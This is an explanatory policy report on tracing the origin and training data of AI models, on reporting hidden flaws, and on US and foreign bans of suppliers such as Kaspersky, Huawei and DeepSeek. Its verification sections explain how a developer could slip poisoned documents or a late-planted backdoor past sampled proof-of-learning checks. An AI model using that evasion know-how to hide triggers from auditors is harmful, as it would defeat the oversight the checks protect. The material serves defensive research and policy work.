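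Developers can force a fixed order on identical hardware, though this is usually slower. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical results on three different types of GPU. They calculated at higher precision than they needed, rounded the results, and recorded which way to round in borderline cases. Their largest model had 117 million weights, compared with R1's 671 billion.

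### Proving which data produced the weights

Another approach is to tolerate small differences and repeat only part of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021):

1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used between them.
2. A verifier chooses some intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training.
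3. The verifier accepts an interval if ‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ, where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the developer's next checkpoint and δ is the permitted difference.

This takes much less computation than full retraining, but the tolerance leaves some room to cheat. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang and colleagues used less computation than honest training requires to forge records that passed the check.

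*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added checks that are harder to evade. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and commits in advance to a random seed. A developer that can't choose the seed freely also loses the control over random numbers needed for one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors.

The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint briefly remembers the text it has just seen. For a piece of text d, the score is

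M(d) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on d)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.0 on d, the difference, M, is 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on d recently. If the developer claims to have just used d but M is close to zero, the record is probably false. The verifier only has to run the model on samples of text, which takes far less computation than training. In experiments on small language models, the researchers' checks caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning.

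A small secret addition is much harder to catch than a false claim about a large part of the data. Suppose a developer trains on 260 billion tokens, saves 1,000 checkpoints, and adds 250 unrecorded poisoned documents in a single interval. A verifier who repeats 50 randomly chosen intervals has a 5% chance of picking that one. Even then, the documents would make up only about 0.16% of its text, so their effect might fall within the tolerance. The verifier also can't run the memorisation test on documents it doesn't have. A backdoor planted in one interval might fade during later training, but the developer could plant it near the end.

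The verifier also needs to see the data, which most companies keep secret. A secure centre like the one in Banbury could hold it. Cryptographers are also working on proofs that reveal nothing about the data, but these were still slow in 2024, when Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights.

Even a perfect proof would have the same limit as binary equivalence. If a contractor had poisoned the data without the developer's knowledge, the proof would correctly link the backdoored model to that data without showing that the data was poisoned.

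### Tracing a renamed or altered model

Researchers can sometimes establish a model's origin without the developer's help. One method is to compare models' weights, because a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the original's. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin.

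Renaming a model doesn't affect such a test. Someone could try to disguise a copy by reordering its weights without changing its outputs, so the researchers developed a second test that first matches up the corresponding parts of the two models. It could also show which parts of a Llama model with 8 billion weights Meta had reused in a version with 3 billion. These tests take little computation compared with training, but the auditor needs both sets of weights and has to include the true original among the models compared. The tests also don't show which model came first.

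A model's behaviour can also be evidence of where it came from. In 2024 a team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama 3-V. Chinese developers noticed that it could read characters from ancient bamboo slips, which they had trained their own model to do using unpublished data, and that it made the same mistakes as their model. The students apologised and withdrew Llama 3-V.

Other cases remain in dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group, HonestAGI, reported a correlation of 0.927 between summary figures for the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied having built on another company's model. A high correlation is convincing only if unrelated models score much lower, because similar designs and training methods could also produce similar figures.

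Distillation is the hardest case, because the new model needn't share any weights with the model whose answers it was trained on. Comparing weights would correctly link the distilled Llama model that CrowdStrike tested to Meta's Llama, but would show no connection with DeepSeek, even though the model was trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1.

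## Who reports hidden behaviour, and what it costs them

The group that accused Huawei of copying one of Alibaba's models stayed anonymous, which protected its members from lawsuits but kept readers from judging their motives. Anyone who finds hidden behaviour in a product takes a risk by reporting it, and vendors have often made that risk worse. Four cases involving phones and laptops show how both sides behaved when the evidence was fairly clear. Reporting a flaw in a model is harder in several ways.

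### Carrier IQ's threat against Trevor Eckhart

In November 2011 Trevor Eckhart, a security researcher in Connecticut, published an analysis of software that came preinstalled on many phones and logged what their owners did. Carrier IQ made the software and supplied it to mobile networks and phone companies. Engadget's *AT&T acquires parts of phone-monitoring company Carrier IQ* (2015) reports that it was on more than 140 million devices and logged activity including calls, text messages, web use and apps. Eckhart had learned part of this from training materials on Carrier IQ's public website, and he posted copies so that others could check his conclusions. He apparently published without warning the company first.

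Carrier IQ took the materials off its site and sent Eckhart a cease-and-desist letter accusing him of copyright infringement and false allegations. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the company demanded that he replace his analysis with a company-written statement disavowing his research. It also asked for contact details for everyone who had obtained the files from him, which would have exposed the people best placed to confirm his findings.

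The EFF took on Eckhart's defence. In its reply, *Carrier IQ's Cease-and-Desist Demand to Trevor Eckhart* (2011), it argued that copying the materials to criticise the software was fair use. The EFF added that it had repeatedly asked which of Eckhart's statements were false, and that Carrier IQ had not named one. Two days later, Carrier IQ (2011) withdrew its demands and apologised, but in a public statement the same day it still denied that its software recorded keystrokes.

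Phone owners sued, and the case lasted years. Courthouse News' *Phone Spying Settlement Gets Judge’s Final OK* reports a $9 million settlement. After fees and costs, about $5.9 million was left for some 42,000 claimants, or roughly $140 each. The article names only Carrier IQ as the payer, but Daniels (2016), in *Consumers Push For $9M Deal In HTC, Samsung Data Suit*, describes a settlement with Samsung, HTC and other phone makers, so it is unclear who paid how much. The settlement came to about 6 cents for each of 140 million devices. Carrier IQ had apparently shut down by the end of 2015, when AT&T took over its software and some of its staff. That was four years after the scandal, and other causes may have contributed.

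### The Lenovo customer who was told he was wrong

From late summer 2014, Lenovo sold laptops with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program from the company Superfish. When the user's cursor rested on a picture of a product, the program showed advertisements for similar ones. To do this on encrypted websites, it installed its own root certificate, a file that made the browser trust any website certificate Superfish had signed. The program could then place itself between the browser and a bank, much as Kryptowire placed a computer between the BLU phone and the internet. Every laptop used the same certificate and the same weak password to protect it. An attacker who extracted the certificate from one laptop could impersonate almost any website to all the others.

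Peter Horne, a technologist who bought one of the laptops in Sydney in January 2015, found the program and reported it to the shop and then to Lenovo's help desk. Lenovo's staff repeatedly told him he was mistaken, according to *Patty's Pioneer, Peter Horne, Exposes Lenovo Security Risk* (2015), an account from a customer group he belonged to. The shop believed him and gave him a refund. Horne then tested demonstration machines in New York, Boston, Sydney and Perth and found the program on other Lenovo models, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2015). Friends put him in touch with a reporter at The New York Times.

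The story broke in February, after other researchers had posted evidence of the strange certificates online. Lenovo announced that it had investigated and found no evidence of security problems. It deleted that statement within hours, according to Techdirt's *Lenovo Quietly Deletes That Bit About 'No Security Concerns' To Superfish*. Lenovo's advisory, *SuperFish Vulnerability* (2015), then rated the severity "High". Superfish continued to insist that customers had never been vulnerable.

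Lenovo's technology chief, Peter Hortensius, told The New York Times that the company thought the early complaints were about websites not working properly. In January it had Superfish turn off its servers, which stopped the advertisements but left the certificate on every laptop. He said Lenovo learned of the certificate problem only in February. This is plausible, since help desks exist to solve customers' problems and may not recognise a security report. Hunton's *Lenovo Reaches Proposed $8.3 Million Settlement Agreement* reports that Lenovo had a profit-sharing agreement with Superfish, which also gave it a reason not to look closely.

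The case cost Lenovo more per device than Carrier IQ's software had cost its defendants. Lenovo paid $7.3 million towards the customers' settlement, and Superfish paid $1 million. Connecticut Attorney General's *Connecticut Leads $3.5M Multistate Settlement with Lenovo* (2017) describes a further settlement with 32 states. Top Class Actions (2019) gives the number of laptops as about 800,000, so Lenovo's share comes to

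($7.3 million + $3.5 million) / 800,000 = $13.50 per laptop

The FTC (2017) also required Lenovo to run a 20-year security programme for preinstalled software, with outside audits. Customers received their first cheques in November 2019, almost five years after Horne's warning.

### Amazon, the trade commission and BLU

Kryptowire, which found that the Adups updater on BLU phones sent copies of text messages to China, was a company with contacts and lawyers. It said in November 2016 that it had informed Google, Amazon, Adups and BLU. TNW's *Blu phones have been secretly sending your texts to China* (2016) reports that BLU said it had known nothing until then. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because the FTC alleged that BLU had never assessed Adups's privacy or security practices before hiring it and had no written security standards for its suppliers.

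The quickest penalty came from Amazon, which suspended sales of BLU phones in 2016 and again in the summer of 2017, after Kryptowire reported that some models were still sending data. Digital Trends' *Blu phones pulled from Amazon over Adups spyware concerns* (2017) reports that the second suspension began on a Tuesday and ended that Friday, when BLU called it a "false alarm". CyberScoop noted that Amazon did not immediately resume offering BLU phones at a discount to Prime members. BLU asked reporters for corrections and apologies, but also said its future phones would use Google's updater instead of Adups's.

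BLU and its president, Samuel Ohev-Zion, settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in April 2018. They agreed to run a security programme and submit to outside assessments every two years for 20 years. The FTC announced no payment, but each later violation could cost up to $41,484. According to Hunton's *Mobile Phone Maker BLU Settles FTC Privacy and Data Security Claims* (2018), the settlement became final in September. That was 22 months after Kryptowire's announcement. Adups, which had written the software and received the data, was not a party to the case.

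### Triada's two years in firmware

Doctor Web's *Trojan preinstalled on Android devices infects applications’ processes and downloads malicious modules* (July 2017) was the first public description of Triada in phone firmware. The company named four affected models and notified their manufacturers.

The warning did not stop infected phones from reaching the shops. Doctor Web (2018) also found Triada on the Leagoo M9, a model that was new in December 2017. By then Doctor Web had listed 42 infected models. It traced Leagoo's infection to a software developer in Shanghai, which had given the manufacturer an app to include and instructions to add outside code to Android's system libraries. Leagoo followed those instructions. In mid-March, Doctor Web listed updates for only 11 of the 42 models, and the M9 version without Triada contained a different piece of advertising malware.

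Google's analysts noticed the change in the summer of 2017, but Google didn't publish its own account until June 2019, almost two years after Doctor Web's first report. In the meantime, it worked with manufacturers to clean their phones through updates. Its account named the supplier it believed was responsible but none of the phone brands.

Google depends on those manufacturers to sell phones with its apps, so it had reason to spare them embarrassment. Working quietly may also have got more phones repaired. But owners could not tell from Google's account alone whether a particular phone had been affected, while Doctor Web's list let them check for 42 models. No regulator appears to have penalised the manufacturers, whose main burden was issuing updates.

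### Finders with something to sell

Kryptowire promoted its detection tools in its first announcement of the Adups findings, and Doctor Web ended its report on Triada with an advertisement for its antivirus app.

A reporter's commercial interest is a good reason to be cautious about claims that outsiders can't check, such as guesses about how many other devices are infected or what the supplier intended. It is a much weaker reason to doubt technical findings, which others can check. Džeriņš, the Latvian analyst, confirmed much of Kryptowire's analysis using software from a different phone. Google confirmed that Triada was in the firmware, even though the news reflected badly on Android. BLU said it was paying Kryptowire when Kryptowire criticised its phones again in 2017, which is hard to explain as a sales tactic. Commercial interest also affects what gets published, because a company that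 sells detection tools gains little from announcing that a phone is clean.

Horne and Eckhart had a harder time as individuals. Lenovo dismissed Horne until a newspaper called, and Eckhart needed free legal help to keep his analysis online. Someone also has to pay for weeks of reverse engineering, and a company with a product to sell often has the most reason to.

### Why a model's flaws are harder to report

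Most of these findings were easy to reproduce and refer to. An engineer with the right Lenovo laptop could check for the certificate. Lenovo's advisory had a number, LEN-2015-010, and the Adups flaw has an entry in the public CVE list, which gives each software vulnerability its own identifier. These identifiers make it clear which flaw a manufacturer means when it says it has fixed one.

A behavioural flaw in a model may show up only as a change in a rate. In CrowdStrike's tests, for example, a mention of Tibet raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. Suppose DeepSeek's engineers received this report and ran a Tibetan prompt five times. The chance of getting at least one vulnerable program would be

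1 − (1 − 0.272)^5 ≈ 80%

but without the mention of Tibet it would still be

1 − (1 − 0.19)^5 ≈ 65%

so the five answers would tell them almost nothing. A useful report therefore has to specify the exact version of the weights, the settings, the full set of prompts, how the tester graded the answers, and how many times to repeat them.

CVE numbers mostly go to flaws in the programs around a model. In 2025, for instance, Microsoft's Copilot assistant received CVE-2025-32711 because a malicious email could make it leak a company's data. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, does number behavioural flaws, but developers are not required to use its numbers or respond to them.

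Legal risk depends on how the tester gets access to the model. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone study and change the weights, so a researcher who tests a downloaded copy faces less legal risk than Eckhart did. The licence also disclaims all warranties, which leaves a buyer who finds a flaw with little claim against the developer. Other open-weight licences restrict how people may use the model, and a test that tries to draw out harmful behaviour could breach those restrictions.

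Hosted models are riskier to test. Their terms often forbid the attempts to get around safeguards that testing requires, and the developer can close the tester's account. The image service Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was investigating whether it reproduced frames from films. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research into AI bias and other harmful outputs from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' terms of service, which that law doesn't govern.

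### Rivals and governments as accusers

Kryptowire sold security tools but not phones. In AI, some of the most prominent accusers compete with the developer they accuse, or work for a government that wants its own country's developers to win. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure carried significant risk, similar to the risk from Huawei, because the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate them. OpenAI did not report finding any such manipulation in the weights. When the Commerce Department published its tests of DeepSeek that September, the commerce secretary declared in the announcement that American AI dominates.

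These interests don't make the test results wrong. Open weights are in one respect easier to check than a phone, because everyone can download exactly the same file, but running them can be expensive. Kryptowire's phone cost $59, while the full DeepSeek-R1 needs a server with roughly 700 gigabytes of fast memory. An outsider also needs the accuser's prompts, grading method and results for other models, and CrowdStrike published these only in part. A developer accused by a rival should be able to ask for this material, and a buyer should give little weight to an accusation that comes without it.

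### No recall for downloaded weights

Adups used its own updater to replace the spyware on BLU phones, and manufacturers used updates to remove Triada. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and withdraw the old one, but it can't change the copies on other people's machines or the fine-tuned and converted models that others have made from them.

In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face. Copies that other users had already made stayed available. Hugging Face can delete files from its own site, but not copies on a company's server.

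Security researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a repair before they describe a flaw, because publication helps attackers as well as owners. But downloaded weights with a hidden trigger aren't repaired automatically, so owners are protected only if they hear about the flaw. Publishing the trigger would let owners block it, but it would also let strangers use it. A tester could reduce the harm by privately telling the large hosting companies and known users before going public, but would need a way to find them.

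### A shared system for reporting AI flaws

Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, a group of more than 30 researchers, proposed such a system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They had three main recommendations:

- **A standard report.** Testers would fill in a common form that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. They would also follow agreed rules, such as avoiding harm to real users.
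- **Disclosure programmes with legal protection.** Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, beyond conventional security bugs, and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.
- **A coordination centre.** A central body would pass each report to every developer and other organisation that the flaw might affect.

The third proposal matters most for open-weight models, because telling the original developer may help very few of the people who run the weights. A flaw in Qwen, for example, may be in hundreds of fine-tuned versions with other names. Many attacks also work on several unrelated models, so one developer's fix can leave the others exposed.

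The legal promise would have protected Eckhart, but it binds only the company that makes it. It also assumes that the developer wants to hear about flaws. If the developer had planted a backdoor, an early report would mainly give it time to prepare a denial, so a tester who suspects a backdoor should probably also send the evidence to an independent body.

By 2026 parts of the proposal existed. Google started a separate reward programme for flaws in its AI products in October 2025, but excluded jailbreaks and problems with what a model says, which it asked users to report through the product. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm caused by AI systems. None of these appears to do for behavioural flaws what the CVE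 list does for software flaws, and none can oblige a developer to respond.

### Legal duties in China and the European Union

Some companies have to report flaws by law. China's rule on managing security vulnerabilities in network products and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are the most relevant to models that cross borders.

| | China's rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2021 | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |
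| Who must report | Providers of network products in China | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU |
| What they report | Vulnerabilities in their products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| Who receives it | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Deadline | Two days | An early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 |

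Under the Chinese rule, people who find flaws generally may not publish details before a fix is available, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. A researcher in China who found a backdoor in a Chinese model could therefore face legal trouble for warning a foreign customer or government before the flaw was public.

In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, and followed good practice by reporting it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. In *Sleight of Hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso (2023) concluded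 that the ministry's reporting system also gives Chinese intelligence access to vulnerabilities. If so, the government may learn of a flaw while foreign users are still exposed to it.

It is unclear whether the rule covers model weights. It applies to network products, including software, so it clearly covers a chatbot app or a program that loads a model. But it doesn't mention models, and a tendency to write worse code after a political cue may not count as a "security vulnerability" under the rule. A planted trigger that let an outsider steal data would be more likely to count.

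It is also unclear whether the EU's act covers model weights, because it defines software as consisting of "computer code" and a file of weights is data that code multiplies. The act exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which could exclude some openly published models. But a company that builds a paid product around downloaded weights is the manufacturer of that product, so it must report an actively exploited vulnerability even if the cause lies in a component that someone else made. From December 2027, it must also report a flaw it finds in a component to whoever maintains that component.

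If the act had applied to BLU in 2016, the company would probably have had to alert the authorities within a day of learning what Adups was doing. The duty would be less useful for a suspected backdoor in a model, because it begins only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that somebody is exploiting the flaw. Insecure code of the kind CrowdStrike found would not trigger it until an attacker had used the code.

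The EU's separate AI Act does apply to models themselves, and it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm such as a death, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer that finds a dormant trigger in its own weights may not have to report it under this rule.

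## Procurement bans and removal orders

A duty to report flaws helps a government only after somebody has found one. US authorities that distrust a supplier have usually acted before a flaw is found, by forbidding agencies to buy its products and often by ordering them to remove any they already have. They did this to the Russian security company Kaspersky, to the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, and in 2026 to DeepSeek.

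### What the bans rested on

In none of the main US bans did the government publish an implant that outsiders could examine.

| Measure | Target | Public evidence | Scope | Exceptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security directive, 2017 | Kaspersky | Alleged ties to Russian intelligence; no implant | Removal from federal civilian agencies | Kaspersky code inside other companies' products | Agencies' own budgets |
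| Commerce Department sales ban, 2024 | Kaspersky | Russian law and the software's privileges; no implant | All US sales and updates | Training and threat reports; customers could keep their copies | Fell on Kaspersky and its customers |
| Section 889, 2018 | Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese makers | Warnings from Congress; no implant | Federal purchases, and contractors that use the equipment | Equipment that can't route or read users' traffic; waivers | $4.98 billion in a separate replacement programme |
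| Supply chain act order, 2025 | Acronis, a Swiss software company | Reasons not public | Intelligence agencies | Waivers | No public figure |
| Supply chain act order, 2026 | DeepSeek | Flaws in the phone app; no implant | Federal civilian agencies, including third-party products | Written requests with a "compelling justification" | No public figure |

By contrast, no federal agency appears to have banned Adups's software from government systems, even though Kryptowire published the server addresses, the encryption key and a decrypted text message. One reason may be that few agencies would have bought a $59 phone. But the officials who banned other products were also concerned with what a product could do and whether a hostile government could make the supplier do it.

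Antivirus software reads every file on a computer, sends suspicious ones to its maker and installs its own updates. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to start removing them. A month later, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the NSA. Kaspersky confirmed that its program had uploaded such files in 2014, but said that the program had flagged them as malware and that the company had deleted them. Customers knew that the software uploaded suspected malware, and no published evidence shows whether Russian intelligence exploited this function.

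The 2024 ban stopped Kaspersky from selling to anyone in the United States. Kaspersky had offered to let an outside body verify its products, but the Commerce Department decided that no such arrangement would be enough. Shortly before the deadline for updates, Kaspersky's program removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus, UltraAV. Kaspersky had announced a handover, yet many customers were surprised to find a new program they hadn't agreed to. The switch did no known harm, but it showed that Kaspersky could replace software on customers' computers without their agreement, the kind of control that had worried officials.

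The evidence against Huawei and ZTE was similar. In the published part of its 2012 report, the House intelligence committee mostly faulted the two companies for evasive answers, and it kept further material in a classified annex. In 2020 US officials told The Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly reach phone networks through the access points meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied this, and the officials released no technical details.

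Section 889 of a 2018 defence law covered federal agencies and their contractors. A separate 2020 law required small phone companies that took federal subsidies to remove the equipment, and Congress set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse them. That was about 40% of the $4.98 billion in approved claims. Congress provided the rest in December 2024, twelve years after the committee's warning.

### A standing procedure for exclusion

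The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 grew out of the Kaspersky directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. It replaced one-off measures with a regular procedure, which Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes:

1. A council of several agencies receives a referral about a product or supplier, from inside or outside the government.
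2. The council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend exclusion, removal or both.
3. DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

The supplier gets notice of the recommendation and 30 days to answer it. If the order goes ahead, the supplier can challenge it in a federal appeals court.

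The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order, which bars intelligence agencies from using software from Acronis, a backup and security company. *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) reports that the order took effect on 11 July 2025 with no end date, but the director's office did not publish it until 18 September. Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces the public entry, in which officials state only that they told Acronis the basis for the order. Acronis's other customers therefore can't tell whether officials found something in the code or objected to the company's ownership.

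### What the DeepSeek order requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin used the same act against DeepSeek. Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 has an original release date of 24 July 2026, and DHS published it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 20 October. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) gives the same dates, and Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also places the order in July. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. Whichever date is used, the order existed for at least about three months before the public could read it.

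Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) has the fullest account of the text. Civilian agencies must do two things:

- **Exclude.** They must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once. This includes taking the companies' products off approved lists and online government marketplaces.
- **Remove.** They must immediately take out the DeepSeek products they already have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception.

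The order does not cover national security systems or those that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. A law passed in December 2025 had already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Korea Times notes that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

An agency that wants an exception must show, for example, that removal would stop it from carrying out a critical task, and must describe any other way of reducing the risk. CISA, which is part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception. Agencies must apply "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, if it is counted from 24 July, but runs until 19 December if it is counted from publication. Johnson instead describes the rule as a requirement to apply 60 days in advance.

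### Four reasons, and one about the weights

DHS gave several different kinds of reasons, and most of them don't apply to a copy of the model on an agency's own machines.

| Subject | What DHS wrote | Does it apply to downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted data | Accounts collect personal details and may track users, and prompts may carry sensitive data to China | No |
| Company location | DeepSeek is in China, where the law gives the state wide access to companies' infrastructure | Only if the state influences a model before its release |
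| Phone app | Outside research found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone app | No |
| Models | They "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Yes |

The argument for a ban based on hosted data is strong even if there is no implant. DHS cited a technical examination only for the phone app. NowSecure, a mobile app testing company, reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and protected other data with an outdated cipher whose key was in the app. The Adups updater had the same weakness. This is good evidence of careless engineering, and anyone with the app could check it.

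The sentence about the models is much weaker. It states a possibility true of any model. The sources that Bot Mutiny names from the order's footnotes are DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and NowSecure's analysis, and none of them is a search for a backdoor in the weights. The footnotes may include other sources, and the council also reviewed evidence that it hasn't released. But on the published record, DHS cited no finding that DeepSeek's weights contain anything hidden. The word "malware" also suggests harmful code in the package, which an agency can largely avoid by refusing pickle files and bundled code.

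Until removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, log more of it and flag anything unusual. These steps would detect an employee using the DeepSeek app, but not a backdoor in a locally run model.

Johnson points out that some of the order's privacy concerns could apply equally to other Chinese and American models. The order names only DeepSeek, although US officials have made similar complaints about Moonshot AI and Alibaba, including that Chinese developers trained their models on American models' answers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other companies of this in September 2026, after the order's release. Even if true, the accusation concerns how DeepSeek acquired its abilities, not whether the model would harm a user.

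### Products built on someone else's model

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" clearly covers a program that sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers. It probably also covers R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity fine-tuned to remove censorship and ran on American servers. The Llama model distilled from R1 is harder to classify, because only its training answers came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek has also published training methods that many other developers use. If the phrase covered those methods, agencies would have to remove many American products.

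The Kaspersky directive avoided this difficulty by not covering Kaspersky code in other companies' products. Congress then closed the gap with a ban, effective October 2018, on products that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". Agencies could search their computers for Kaspersky's program, and about 15% of those that reported back had found traces of it. But an agency that buys a chatbot usually can't inspect the model behind it and has to ask the supplier, who may have bought the model from someone else. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge.

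Federal contracts forbid contractors to supply a banned product or use one in the work, and require them to keep checking a government website for new orders, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains. After the Acronis order, contractors were left to guess what counts as "use", according to a commentary in the National Law Review. Doubtful cases would be common with AI. For example, an engineer might ask a coding assistant for help with one function in a government program without knowing which model the assistant runs on.

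### The comparison with Huawei and drones

A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published a month after the DeepSeek order, compares Chinese AI models with earlier Chinese telecom equipment and drones. Small rural phone companies kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after the 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well. The Chinese company DJI then sold inexpensive drones to police forces, farmers and power line operators. By the time the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025, much of the country depended on DJI drones. The committees expect AI models to be a worse problem, because anyone can download, adapt and rename one, and replacing it can take months.

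The comparison with Huawei equipment is convincing about how a cheap product spreads, but less so about the cost of removing it. A phone company had to send crews to its towers, while a business that uses a model through a standard interface can sometimes switch to another in an afternoon. Replacement takes longer if the business has fine-tuned the model or built an agent around its behavior, because it must repeat the training and testing. Huawei also kept supplying updates to its equipment, whereas a downloaded model needs nothing further from its developer.

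The committees also warn about dependence on Chinese models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate their own agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Neither change would affect copies already downloaded under earlier terms, but a company that planned to upgrade could find the next version expensive or unavailable.

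The report has twelve recommendations. Smalley lists five of them:

- create an American programme for open-weight models
- set a standard for documenting where a model came from
- create an AI bill of materials
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- test Chinese models systematically

A bill of materials and regular testing would be useful wherever a model was developed. The proposed ban would go much further than the DeepSeek order because it would apply to every Chinese developer and extend to private infrastructure.

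Other proposals also go beyond DeepSeek. *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants Congress to pass his No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep all models from "foreign adversary" countries off federal systems. The version introduced in June 2025 had exceptions for research and counterterrorism (SecurityWeek, *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*). In July 2026 the government reportedly also wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese models, which many had adopted to save money (Cooper, 2026, *CNBC*).

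### Restrictions elsewhere, and China's own

Most early restrictions on DeepSeek applied to the app. Italy's privacy regulator ordered it blocked in January 2025 because of doubts about how the company handled personal data. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices soon afterwards, and South Korea restricted it on government computers that February.

US states acted at the same time. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* required state employees to delete DeepSeek's applications by 12 February 2025 and banned anyone from using them on state networks. The order refers to applications that DeepSeek developed, so it may not cover DeepSeek's weights inside another company's software. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also have covered other Chinese models on state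 devices.

The Czech Republic distinguished more carefully between DeepSeek's online services and its open models. In July 2025 its cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's apps, website and programming interface, and the government barred them from public administration. The warning exempted the open models if people could examine them and they ran entirely on local machines, without contacting the company's servers. Officials thus addressed the risk they had evidence for and accepted the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

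China objects to the US measures but has taken similar ones. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Bot Mutiny. In 2014, China dropped Kaspersky and the American company Symantec from a list of antivirus software approved for government purchase, leaving only Chinese suppliers. In 2023, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, citing serious security problems that it did not describe. In 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

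These measures show that governments with very different interests reason in the same way about technology they can't fully inspect, though one government's measures don't excuse another's.

### The case for acting without proof

Supporters of bans can argue that no inspection will clear a product. For years, Huawei's review centre in Britain couldn't confirm that the code it read was the code in use, and a skilled attacker may be able to hide a backdoor in weights from any auditor. A government that waited for proof might therefore never act.

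How much this matters depends on what is at stake. An agency that considers only money should switch to a model it trusts if

p × L > C

where p is the chance of a harmful backdoor, L is the loss it would cause and C is the extra cost of switching. Suppose the model helps to run a payments system, L is $500 million and C is $1 million. Switching is then worthwhile if p is above

1 / 500 = 0.2%

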